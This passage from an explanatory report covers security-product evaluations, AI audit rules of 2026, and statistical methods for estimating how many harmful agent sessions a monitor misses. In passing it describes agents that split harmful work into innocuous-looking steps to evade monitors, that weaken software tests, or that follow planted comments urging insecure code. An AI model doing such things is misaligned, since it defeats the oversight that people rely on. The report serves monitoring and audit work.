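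MITRE publishes the data without ranking anyone, which lets each vendor choose how to present its results. In the 2023 round, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%, using a looser definition of detection that included attack steps that appeared in a product's logs without setting off an alert.

Several vendors again advertised 100% in 2025, each in particular categories, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025). CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported detecting everything. Forrester noted that CrowdStrike's product produced a handful of detections in each scenario and Sophos's produced hundreds, although the Sophos console may hide some of the minor ones. The two products would give an analyst very different workloads, which the percentage doesn't show. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen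 had warned after the 2024 round that vendors claiming 100% were probably showing only flattering parts of the results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a contest.

### Staying out of the test

About 30 vendors took part in 2022, nearly as many in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all announced in 2025 that they would not enter. Microsoft wanted to put its resources into its own security programme and new products, and the other two gave similar reasons.

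MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that taking part uses a lot of staff time and that, as his team tries to make the test harder every year, "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". A forum where MITRE and the vendors used to discuss the test's aims had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, pointed out that MITRE began recording the volume of alerts in 2024, which makes noisy settings harder to hide. CrowdStrike entered in 2025, although its own Igal Gofman called the evaluations "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity.

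Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered most. A vendor that expects a poor result has a strong incentive to give the same explanation as one that is really short of staff. Microsoft was still using its result in marketing in December 2024.

Overall results can also be distorted when vendors leave a test. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024, while the average in 2025 was close to 100%. It attributes the jump partly to weaker vendors leaving. If that is right, the average could have risen without any product getting better. Their departure can't fully explain the rise, because the tests differ from year to year and some of the vendors that left had been among the top scorers, such as SentinelOne, which detected 108 of 109 steps in 2022. But a buyer comparing the two years' results would learn very little about whether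 detection had improved.

### PIVOT and the terms of an independent test

In September 2026 SE Labs, a British testing company, launched a rival programme called PIVOT. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that all five have taken part in MITRE's evaluations at some point. Palo Alto Networks skipped MITRE's 2025 round to concentrate on its products but joined PIVOT, so it evidently had no objection to outside testing in general.

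PIVOT follows each attack from the first break-in to the theft or destruction of data. It separates a product that stopped the attack early from one that raised an alert while the attacker carried on. Its rules differ from MITRE's on several points where vendors could use MITRE's rules to their advantage.

| | MITRE, 2025 | PIVOT, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Vendors that choose to | Vendors that SE Labs invites, at least at first |
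| What vendors know beforehand | Which attackers MITRE will imitate | The method and the start and end dates, but not the attackers |
| Product settings | Vendors can adjust them during the test | No artificial set-ups; SE Labs encourages typical customer settings |
| Who interprets the results | MITRE does not rank products, so vendors and analysts do | SE Labs scores products; Gartner and Forrester can examine the evidence |

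SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* confirms that the company keeps the attackers' identities secret until testing ends, so vendors can't prepare for those specific attackers. Giving two large analyst firms the underlying evidence before publication is also a safeguard, as long as their analysts have time to check it. The results are due in January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the rules work.

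Buyers should ask who pays for any such test. Clancy described MITRE's returning vendors as "repeat customers", which suggests that vendors pay. SE Labs promotes PIVOT to vendors partly as a way to show how their products perform, but its description of the programme gives no information about fees. A laboratory that depends on vendors for income has a reason to keep them happy, even if no vendor ever interferes with a result. Making a test harder can drive vendors away, as happened at MITRE.

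Whoever chooses the attacks and the settings can decide much of the result before testing begins. Evolv's alleged help with the stadium experiment is a reason for buyers to ask who made those choices. Buyers should also ask whether the tester was free to add attacks the vendor had not expected.

It also matters whether the tester is free to publish the results. SE Labs ran a private pilot of PIVOT with six or more vendors and has promised to release every vendor's full results from the public round. A private trial is a sensible way to fix problems in a new test, but it also lets vendors see how they do before they commit to a public one. It is safest for the tester and the vendor to agree before the first attack that the tester will publish whatever it finds. A buyer that pays for its own test should make sure its contract lets it share the results with other customers.

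### The audit duties of 2026

AI companies that monitor their own agents are both the monitor's supplier and its customer, so even fewer people have a reason to look for what it misses. Two measures from 2026 are supposed to bring in outsiders.

The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document that six large AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that "controls, monitoring and detection" are working as intended, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and a board committee to oversee it all. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

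The companies have since agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring an auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments that Stan and Mascellino list sets a minimum catch rate or a method for measuring one.

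Two auditors could both report that they had assessed the controls after doing very different checks, depending on how they interpret "working as intended". One might confirm that the monitor is switched on and that its flags reach a reviewer. The other might hire people to attack it, or read a sample of the sessions it passed.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Starting in 2028, companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*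 (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

The auditor verifies that the developer complies with its own safety framework. The law prescribes the framework's subjects, which include catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The developer decides what to commit to on each subject. An auditor can test a promise that a monitor will catch a stated share of harmful sessions, but a developer that promises only to monitor agent activity can comply with a very poor monitor.

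According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. That rules out an auditor who owns shares in the company. But the developer still hires the auditor, as SoundThinking did for ShotSpotter, and the auditor may hope for next year's contract.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Redaction may be necessary, because a full account of a monitor's weaknesses would help people evade it, but it could also remove the counts a reader needs. For an audit to support a catch rate, the auditor would have to choose the cases, run the monitor at its everyday threshold, look for misses among unflagged sessions and report the numbers, whatever they are. A company can ask its auditor to do all of this, but these summaries of the accord and the Illinois law mention no requirement that it do so. An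 auditor could truthfully certify a developer whose monitor misses nine in ten harmful sessions, as long as the developer's framework never promised a better rate.

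## Check a random sample of what the monitor let through

An auditor who is free to look for misses can start by reading a random sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag. Facebook's prevalence figure comes from the same kind of sampling. Planted cases test the monitor only on the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant, but a random sample can turn up any kind that is common enough to appear in it and that the reviewers recognise.

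The procedure has five steps:

1. List every session that the monitor read and left unflagged during the period. Decide how many to sample before anyone opens one.
2. Draw that number at random, so that every session has the same chance of selection. Sessions from one quiet week, or ones that a manager thought worth a look, won't do.
3. Mix in some flagged sessions and strip out the monitor's scores and comments, so that reviewers can't tell which sessions it passed.
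4. Have the reviewers judge every session by the same definition of harm.
5. Divide the harmful unflagged sessions they find by the number of unflagged sessions they read, then multiply by the total number of unflagged sessions. The result is an estimate of the misses.

The third step matters because a reviewer who knows that the monitor passed a session will expect to find nothing in it. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that an estimated catch rate is meaningful only if the judgments behind it are independent of the process under test. In their field, document searches for lawsuits, the same reviewers' decisions often train the search software, determine when it stops and are then used to check it. A monitor's supplier would create the same problem if the staff who tuned the monitor to ignore certain sessions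 also judged whether those sessions were harmful.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the invented company reads 3,000 of its 999,000 unflagged sessions and finds nothing harmful. The monitor could still easily have missed several hundred harmful sessions, because the company has read only 0.3% of the unflagged ones.

To find the largest number of misses that is still plausible, let *p* be the share of unflagged sessions that are harmful. One random session is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random sessions are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier the company would have to be to draw a clean sample. By convention, statisticians draw the line where that luck would occur only 5% of the time:

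(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

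For the invented company, the limit is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1% of unflagged sessions, which is 999 misses. The catch rate could be as low as 400 / (400 + 999), or 29%. A larger sample with no misses would raise that minimum.

| Unflagged sessions read, all harmless | Misses that could remain | Lowest plausible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 999 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 57% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 80% |
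| 67,000 | 45 | 90% |
| 142,000 | 21 | 95% |

At five minutes each, reading 67,000 sessions would take about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's working time. Even then, the sample would be clean only 5% of the time if the monitor caught exactly 90%, and about 75% of the time if it caught 99%.

A small sample is still worth reading, because it can expose a very bad monitor. If the monitor caught only 10% of harmful sessions, it would miss 3,600 in the month, and a sample of 3,000 would contain about 11 of them. Finding none would almost rule out a catch rate that low.

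### Scaling up the misses

Suppose the company keeps reviewing until it has read 10,000 unflagged sessions, as it had planned from the start, and finds one miss. Its reviewers have now confirmed 400 hits and one miss, for an apparent catch rate of 400 / 401, or 99.8%. Verification bias again inflates this figure, because the reviewers read every flagged session but only about one in 100 of the unflagged ones.

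Weighting the miss corrects the estimate. Each unflagged session in the sample represents 99.9 sessions in the full set, so one miss in the sample suggests about 100 misses in the month. The estimated catch rate is then 400 / 500, or 80%.

Medical researchers use the same correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983. Doctors usually send patients for a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they seldom learn about the cancers that a scan missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

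| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 cases among all 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected catch rate is 67 / 117, or 57%.

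The correction works only if doctors chose whom to check based on the scan result alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review in a medical journal, warns that using other information about patients distorts the results. If doctors biopsied people with normal scans because they had felt a lump, those people would be more likely to have cancer than others with normal scans, and scaling up their cases would overestimate the number of misses. For the same reason, the invented company cannot scale up the one miss its staff reported, because nobody knows how many sessions it should represent.

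Even with a random sample, an estimate based on one miss is very uncertain. A sample of 10,000 could plausibly contain one miss if the month's total number of misses were anywhere from about 3 to 560. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 42% to 99%, so the supplier's figure of 95% could still be right.

Cronin and Vickers show how much a catch rate can depend on a single case. In their example, the catch rate is 57% if five cancers are found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 77% if two are found, 87% if one is found and 100% if none are. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 participants had the confirming examination. The study reported a corrected catch rate of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

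The estimate is steadier when the sample contains more misses. Cronin and Vickers describe a heart disease study that found 32 misses, which gave a catch rate of 65%. They calculated that finding 25 misses would have raised the rate only to 68%, and finding 40 would have lowered it only to 62%. A buyer should therefore ask how many misses the sample contained, as well as how many sessions the reviewers read.

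### The lawyers who expected 75%

A well-known study of document search shows how badly users can misjudge a catch rate when they see only what a system returns. In the late 1970s, a contractor was defending a $237 million lawsuit over the construction of BART, the San Francisco area's rail network. It kept the case documents in STAIRS, an IBM full-text search system. Blair (1996) recalls in *STAIRS Redux* that IBM claimed catch rates of 80–90% from internal studies.

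*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS on the contractor's database of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for changes. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

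The researchers then looked for what the lawyers had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so sampling the whole database would have meant far too much reading. Instead, they sampled the parts where missed documents seemed most likely to be. If a search had required four terms, for example, they looked at documents that contained some but not all of them. They sent random samples of these documents to the lawyers to judge, without the lawyers knowing that their own searches had failed to find them.

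For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with a range of 2.8% to 78.7%. On average, 79% of the documents returned were relevant, so the lawyers saw mostly useful material and could not see what the searches had missed. The true catch rate was probably below 20%, because relevant documents outside the places sampled did not count as misses. Blair and Maron thought they might have found less than half of the missing documents.

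The lawyers missed many of the documents because they searched for the word "accident", while people involved in the accident, who might be to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The documents they missed therefore differed systematically from the ones they found, and some may have mattered more to the case.

Gerard Salton, a prominent researcher in the field, objected that this performance was typical of working search systems, and even good. STAIRS may have done as well as its rivals, but the lawyers had still found only about a quarter as many of the relevant documents as they believed. We can't infer from the 20% figure how well a modern AI monitor works, because STAIRS could only match words. The study is better evidence about users' confidence and the effort needed to check it. The work took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Blair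 later warned that evaluators who search carelessly for misses will overestimate how much a system finds.

### How lawyers sample discarded documents today

Courts and lawyers now have a standard check for this problem, called elusion testing. After a search, the side handing over documents reads a random sample of those it is holding back as irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant.

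A low elusion rate, the share of held-back documents that are relevant, can look reassuring. In a 2023 patent dispute with another company, O2COOL, Deal Genius searched its emails again and handed over 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 it had held back and found two that were relevant. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over the documents, put the elusion rate at 0.08% in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* and mentioned 2% as an example of a benchmark that parties might agree on.

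However, two documents in the sample suggest about 490 in the full set, nine times as many as Deal Genius had just handed over. The sample is too small to give a reliable total, which could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. Favro warned that a low elusion rate offers little reassurance when the discarded set is large and relevant documents are rare. One extra search had already found 28 more documents, all relevant, and Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another.

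The sample size was probably deliberate. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), legal search developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, because that many are enough to estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points. For the invented company's 999,000 unflagged sessions, two percentage points is about 20,000 sessions, or 50 times the number of hits. A buyer should ask for the margin of error as a number of missed sessions.

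A supplier can also get a clean sample by testing repeatedly. Under a rule called "accept on zero", some legal teams stop searching once a sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant. If the sample does contain something relevant, they use it to retrain the software and test again later. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes the results look too good, because a team is more likely to stop after a lucky sample.

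If the invented company's monitor caught only 50% of harmful sessions, it would miss 400, and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would have a 30% chance of containing none of them. If the auditor drew five such samples, there would be an 83% chance that at least one contained no misses. The auditor should therefore report every sample, including those taken before any change to the monitor. If the monitor has not changed, the auditor can combine the samples into one larger sample.

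### Reading more where misses are likely

Reviewers who check a plain random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless sessions. They can find more misses for the same effort by sampling suspicious sessions more heavily, provided that somebody corrects for the uneven selection by weighting each reviewed session by one divided by its chance of selection. A session with a one-in-three chance then counts as three, and one with a one-in-100 chance counts as 100.

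Suppose 9,000 of the invented company's unflagged sessions scored just below the monitor's threshold, and the other 990,000 scored lower. The company could split its 10,000 readings between these two groups:

| Score | Sessions | Read | Weight | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Lower | 990,000 | 7,000 | 141 | 0 | 0 |

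The estimated catch rate is 400 / 460, or 87%. A plain sample of 10,000 would probably have contained at most one or two of those 60 near-misses. The company can see from the 20 real examples what kind of harm falls just short of the threshold.

But by the rule of three, the low-scoring group could still contain about 424 misses, which would bring the catch rate down to about 45%. Reading more sessions near the threshold won't find harmful sessions that the monitor scored as perfectly innocent. A different detector's score may be better for locating those. Whichever score the company uses, it should keep reading some sessions from every part of the range, because the estimate can't cover sessions that had no chance of being selected.

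Mohl and colleagues used this kind of design to test their transcript scanners, aiming to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. The effect of weighting on the scanners that used the model GPT-5.4 varied widely:

| Flaw the scanner looked for | Violations flagged in the graded sample | Catch rate after weighting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear answer format | 14 of 20 (70%) | 25% | 13–51% |
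| Leaked answers | 52 of 62 (84%) | 70% | 58–84% |
| Tool failure | 9 of 10 (90%) | 74% | 42–100% |
| Answers open to guessing | 18 of 19 (95%) | 93% | 80–100% |

The scanner for unclear answer formats missed only six violations in the graded sample, but those six represented many more among the ungraded transcripts. Weighting made almost no difference for the guessing scanner. A buyer who saw only the unweighted percentages could not have told which of the four would fall sharply after weighting. The intervals are wide because violations were scarce. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed violations for each scanner but did not reach that number for any, even with sampling designed to find more.

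Other researchers have looked for ways to estimate an AI model's own failure rate from fewer answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues created unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful answers more often, and corrected for the difference when estimating how often the original would produce them. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, where plain sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

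*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older engineering method that estimates the rate of a rare failure in stages. Each stage keeps the tenth of cases that score closest to failure and generates new cases like them for the next stage. Because each stage keeps one case in ten, five stages reach a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases. To estimate a rate that low to within 10%, plain sampling needs about 10 million cases, and the staged method needs about 100,000.

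Both methods save effort by generating new cases, so they could help a company estimate how often its agent would misbehave in a given situation, but they cannot count the misses in last month's records. The staged method also depends on a good score. When Wang and colleagues applied it to attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, they estimated how often the score was high and then corrected for its errors. The correction uses the score's catch rate on labelled examples. If those examples leave out subtle attacks, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimated number of failures too low. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction.

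### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations for the invented company assume that its reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. If they recognise only half, a clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 2,000 misses instead of 999, and the lowest plausible catch rate falls from 29% to 17%. Showing a catch rate of at least 90% would take a clean sample of about 135,000 instead of 67,000. Mohl and colleagues made the same adjustment when planning their study. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, they needed about 59 clean transcripts with perfect graders, or 119 with graders who caught half of the violations.

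Reviewers may overlook harm in flagged sessions too. If they recognised half of the harmful sessions among both the flagged and the unflagged, the true numbers of hits and misses would both be double their counts, and the estimated catch rate would stay the same. But they will probably do better on flagged sessions if they can use the monitor's explanation to find the harm. Mohl and colleagues found some flaws that their graders would have struggled to identify without the scanners' help. The graders of the final test set could see the scanners' output, which may have made violations easier to spot in flagged transcripts than in unflagged ones. If so, even the weighted catch rates are too high.

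The opposite mistake, calling a harmless session harmful, can distort the estimate more. If reviewers did this with one harmless session in 1,000, they would report about ten misses that never happened in a sample of 10,000, and scaling up would turn these into about 1,000. Added to the 100 misses estimated earlier, they would reduce the invented monitor's estimated catch rate from 80% to 27%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss before anyone scales up the count, which takes little work because there are so few.

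It is harder to measure how much harm the reviewers overlook. Blair and Maron sent their lawyers some of the same documents more than once, and the lawyers never changed a verdict from relevant to irrelevant or back. But consistent reviewers can still be wrong. A reviewer who does not understand a piece of code may pass it every time, and so may a colleague with the same training.

The company can correct for harmful sessions that its reviewers overlook by mixing known harmful sessions into the sample they read. If the reviewers find 30 of 40 known harmful sessions, the company can divide its estimate of 100 misses by 0.75, which gives 133 misses and a catch rate of 75% for the monitor. The added sessions need to be about as hard to recognise as the monitor's real misses, because reviewers who find every deleted folder may still overlook a software test that an agent has weakened.

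## Compare the monitor with a second detector

A company can run a second, separately built detector over the same traffic and have reviewers check the sessions that it flags but the first monitor passed. Each session they confirm as harmful is a miss by the first monitor. This can uncover many more misses than reviewing a random sample of the same size.

Suppose the invented company runs a second detector over the month's sessions, and reviewers confirm that 300 of the sessions the detector flagged are harmful. The first monitor also flagged 240 of those 300.

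| Confirmed harmful sessions | Second detector flagged | Second detector passed |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor flagged | 240 | 160 |
| First monitor passed | 60 | unknown |

The company now knows of 460 harmful sessions, of which the first monitor caught 400. Its catch rate for the month is therefore at most 400 / 460, or 87%, and any sessions that both detectors missed would lower it further. If the monitor had caught 95% of harmful sessions, it would have missed only about 21, but the second detector found 60 that it missed. Unless the reviewers misjudged most of those 60 sessions, the supplier's figure is wrong for that month.

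### Estimating the total from two lists

The overlap between the lists can also be used to estimate how many harmful sessions neither detector found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the population.

The first monitor caught 240 of the second detector's 300 cases, or 80%. If those 300 are typical of all harmful sessions, the monitor caught 80% of the whole. Its 400 cases are then 80% of the total, so the total is 500. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the two lists, *m* for the overlap and *N* for the total:

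*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

That leaves 40 harmful sessions that neither detector found.

The formula is unstable when the lists are short. If two detectors find eight and six cases with one in common, it gives a total of 48, and if they have none in common it divides by zero. Chapman's correction, from 1951, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

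*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the two short lists, this gives about 31 with one shared case and 62 with none, so a single shared case still halves the estimate. For the company's longer lists, it gives 499.8, almost the same as before. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that puts the 95% interval at roughly 482 to 518 harmful sessions, or a catch rate of 77% to 83%.

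### Misses that neither detector can see

That narrow interval accounts only for chance variation. The estimate is right only if the detectors' misses are independent, meaning the second detector is as likely to catch a session the first missed as one the first caught.

Suppose the month also contained 200 harmful sessions that neither detector could catch, perhaps because the agent had split the harmful work into steps that each looked ordinary. The true total would be 700, and the first monitor's catch rate would be 57%. But the two lists would still contain 400 and 300 cases, with 240 in common, so the company would calculate the same total of 500 and the same catch rate of 80%.

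Statisticians measure this kind of dependence as a correlation. It is 0 if the two detectors miss the same sessions only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. Every row of this table fits the company's two lists:

| Harmful sessions in total | Missed by both | Correlation between misses | First monitor's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| 600 | 140 | 0.28 | 67% |
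| 700 | 240 | 0.40 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 540 | 0.53 | 40% |

The company can't tell from the lists which row applies to it. Doerfler and colleagues avoid the problem by using a random sample as one of the two lists, because a case's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on whether the other detector can catch it.

Misses can be dependent even if the two detectors have nothing in common, because some sessions are harder to recognise than others. In the earlier example of 400 obvious and 400 subtle sessions, the monitor caught 95% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Suppose a second detector catches 70% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones, and works independently of the monitor within each group. It would find 300 cases, about 267 of which the monitor also caught. The formula would then give a total of 449 cases when there are actually 800, and a catch rate of 89% when the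 true rate is 50%.

Other errors make the monitor look worse than it is. If the second list contains cases that aren't harmful, the estimated total comes out too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, using a complete list of the places where one file used material from another. About 18% of the matches from a simple text search were wrong, which made the two-list estimate 22% too high. The estimate also comes out too high when the two detectors tend to catch different cases, as when one specialises in data theft and the other in sabotage.

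The company should therefore let its supplier examine and dispute the 60 cases that only the second detector found. If 50 of them turned out to be harmless, the estimated total would fall to 417 and the first monitor's catch rate would rise to 96%.

### Software inspections and missing log entries

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several inspectors have read it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared the estimates with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough. The researchers recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

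In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, because software development doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They proposed adjusting the estimate with a factor based on experience. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded that most of the software studies had evaluated the method and that experience of applying it was still lacking. The method did badly for teams with two inspectors, and a company with two monitors is in the same position.

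A more recent test, reported in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), involved AI agents. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and, in the main runs, repeatedly shut down the components that delivered two of its logs, so real records went missing. A third record showed the system's final state, such as which entries existed. Theodoro treated the two logs as one list and the final state as the other. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many of them on a laptop that was asleep or low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the rate falls to 90%.

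Without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates averaged 54 actions too low. The two logs had lost records in the same outages, so their overlap gave little information about what both had missed. In a separate simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time and was hardly any wider than before.

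Theodoro sets six conditions for relying on the method. An auditor has to check them in the design of the system, because the estimate gives no sign when one of them fails. They concern logs, but each has a rough equivalent for monitors:

| Theodoro's condition | Equivalent for two monitors |
|---|---|
| No counter of all actions is available | Nobody already has a complete count of harmful sessions |
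| Records in different logs can be matched exactly | Both lists identify each session by the same number |
| At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and no log loses a whole batch at once | Both monitors read every type of session, and neither drops whole batches |
| One record is of a different kind | One detector uses different evidence, such as changed files instead of transcripts |
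| Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as the others | The different detector is as good at catching the first monitor's misses as its hits |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | The interval allows for one fault that causes many misses at once |

The fifth condition is the hardest to check because it concerns the sessions nobody has found. Theodoro's test covered only one system, and no agent in the test deliberately hid its actions, so it is weak evidence that a company could meet the condition with an agent trying to evade monitoring.

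### Errors that AI models share

Two AI models from different companies may not be independent detectors, because their makers train them on similar text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share errors.

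*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence.

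The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts that into the number of independent votes the panel was worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the errors they shared.

Kohli's correlation of 0.39 is almost exactly the one in the invented company's case with 200 extra hidden sessions, so a true catch rate of 57% is quite plausible when the estimate is 80%. This is not a prediction, because Kohli measured errors about sentences, and two monitors' misses of harmful agent sessions may not have the same correlation.

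In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report the experiment closest to a comparison of two monitors. They had 15 models judge the same true and false statements, and counted the false statements that both members of a pair accepted, much as two monitors might both pass a harmful session. They took verdicts both from the models' answers and from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With probes, the second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. A company that looked only at disagreements would never find the rest, which both models shared.

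Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false statements that both models accepted. With one type of probe, that share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type, the share was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9%) than for models from the same family (8.4%).

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked both models about a statement and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. The method misses shared errors when both models accept a false statement and reject its true opposite, because those answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. Contradictions in the models' answers revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the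 dataset.

### When a model judges its own work

Some companies ask an AI agent to check its own actions, for example by reviewing code it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in the conversation as something they have just done.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on several tasks:

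- The models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated whether the patches were correct.
- They wrote patches after reading planted comments that encouraged insecure code, then rated the security risk and decided whether to approve the patch. The researchers kept only the patches that followed the planted instructions.
- They rated the risk of actions on a computer in 200 scenarios involving things like phishing emails and fake malware warnings.
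- They handled a company's email in a simulation where they could leak confidential documents, and rated the risk of what they had done.

The researchers also ran simpler tests with multiple-choice questions and stories about moral dilemmas. They compared ratings of the same action in three formats. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other two, the model rated the action either in the same reply that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question.

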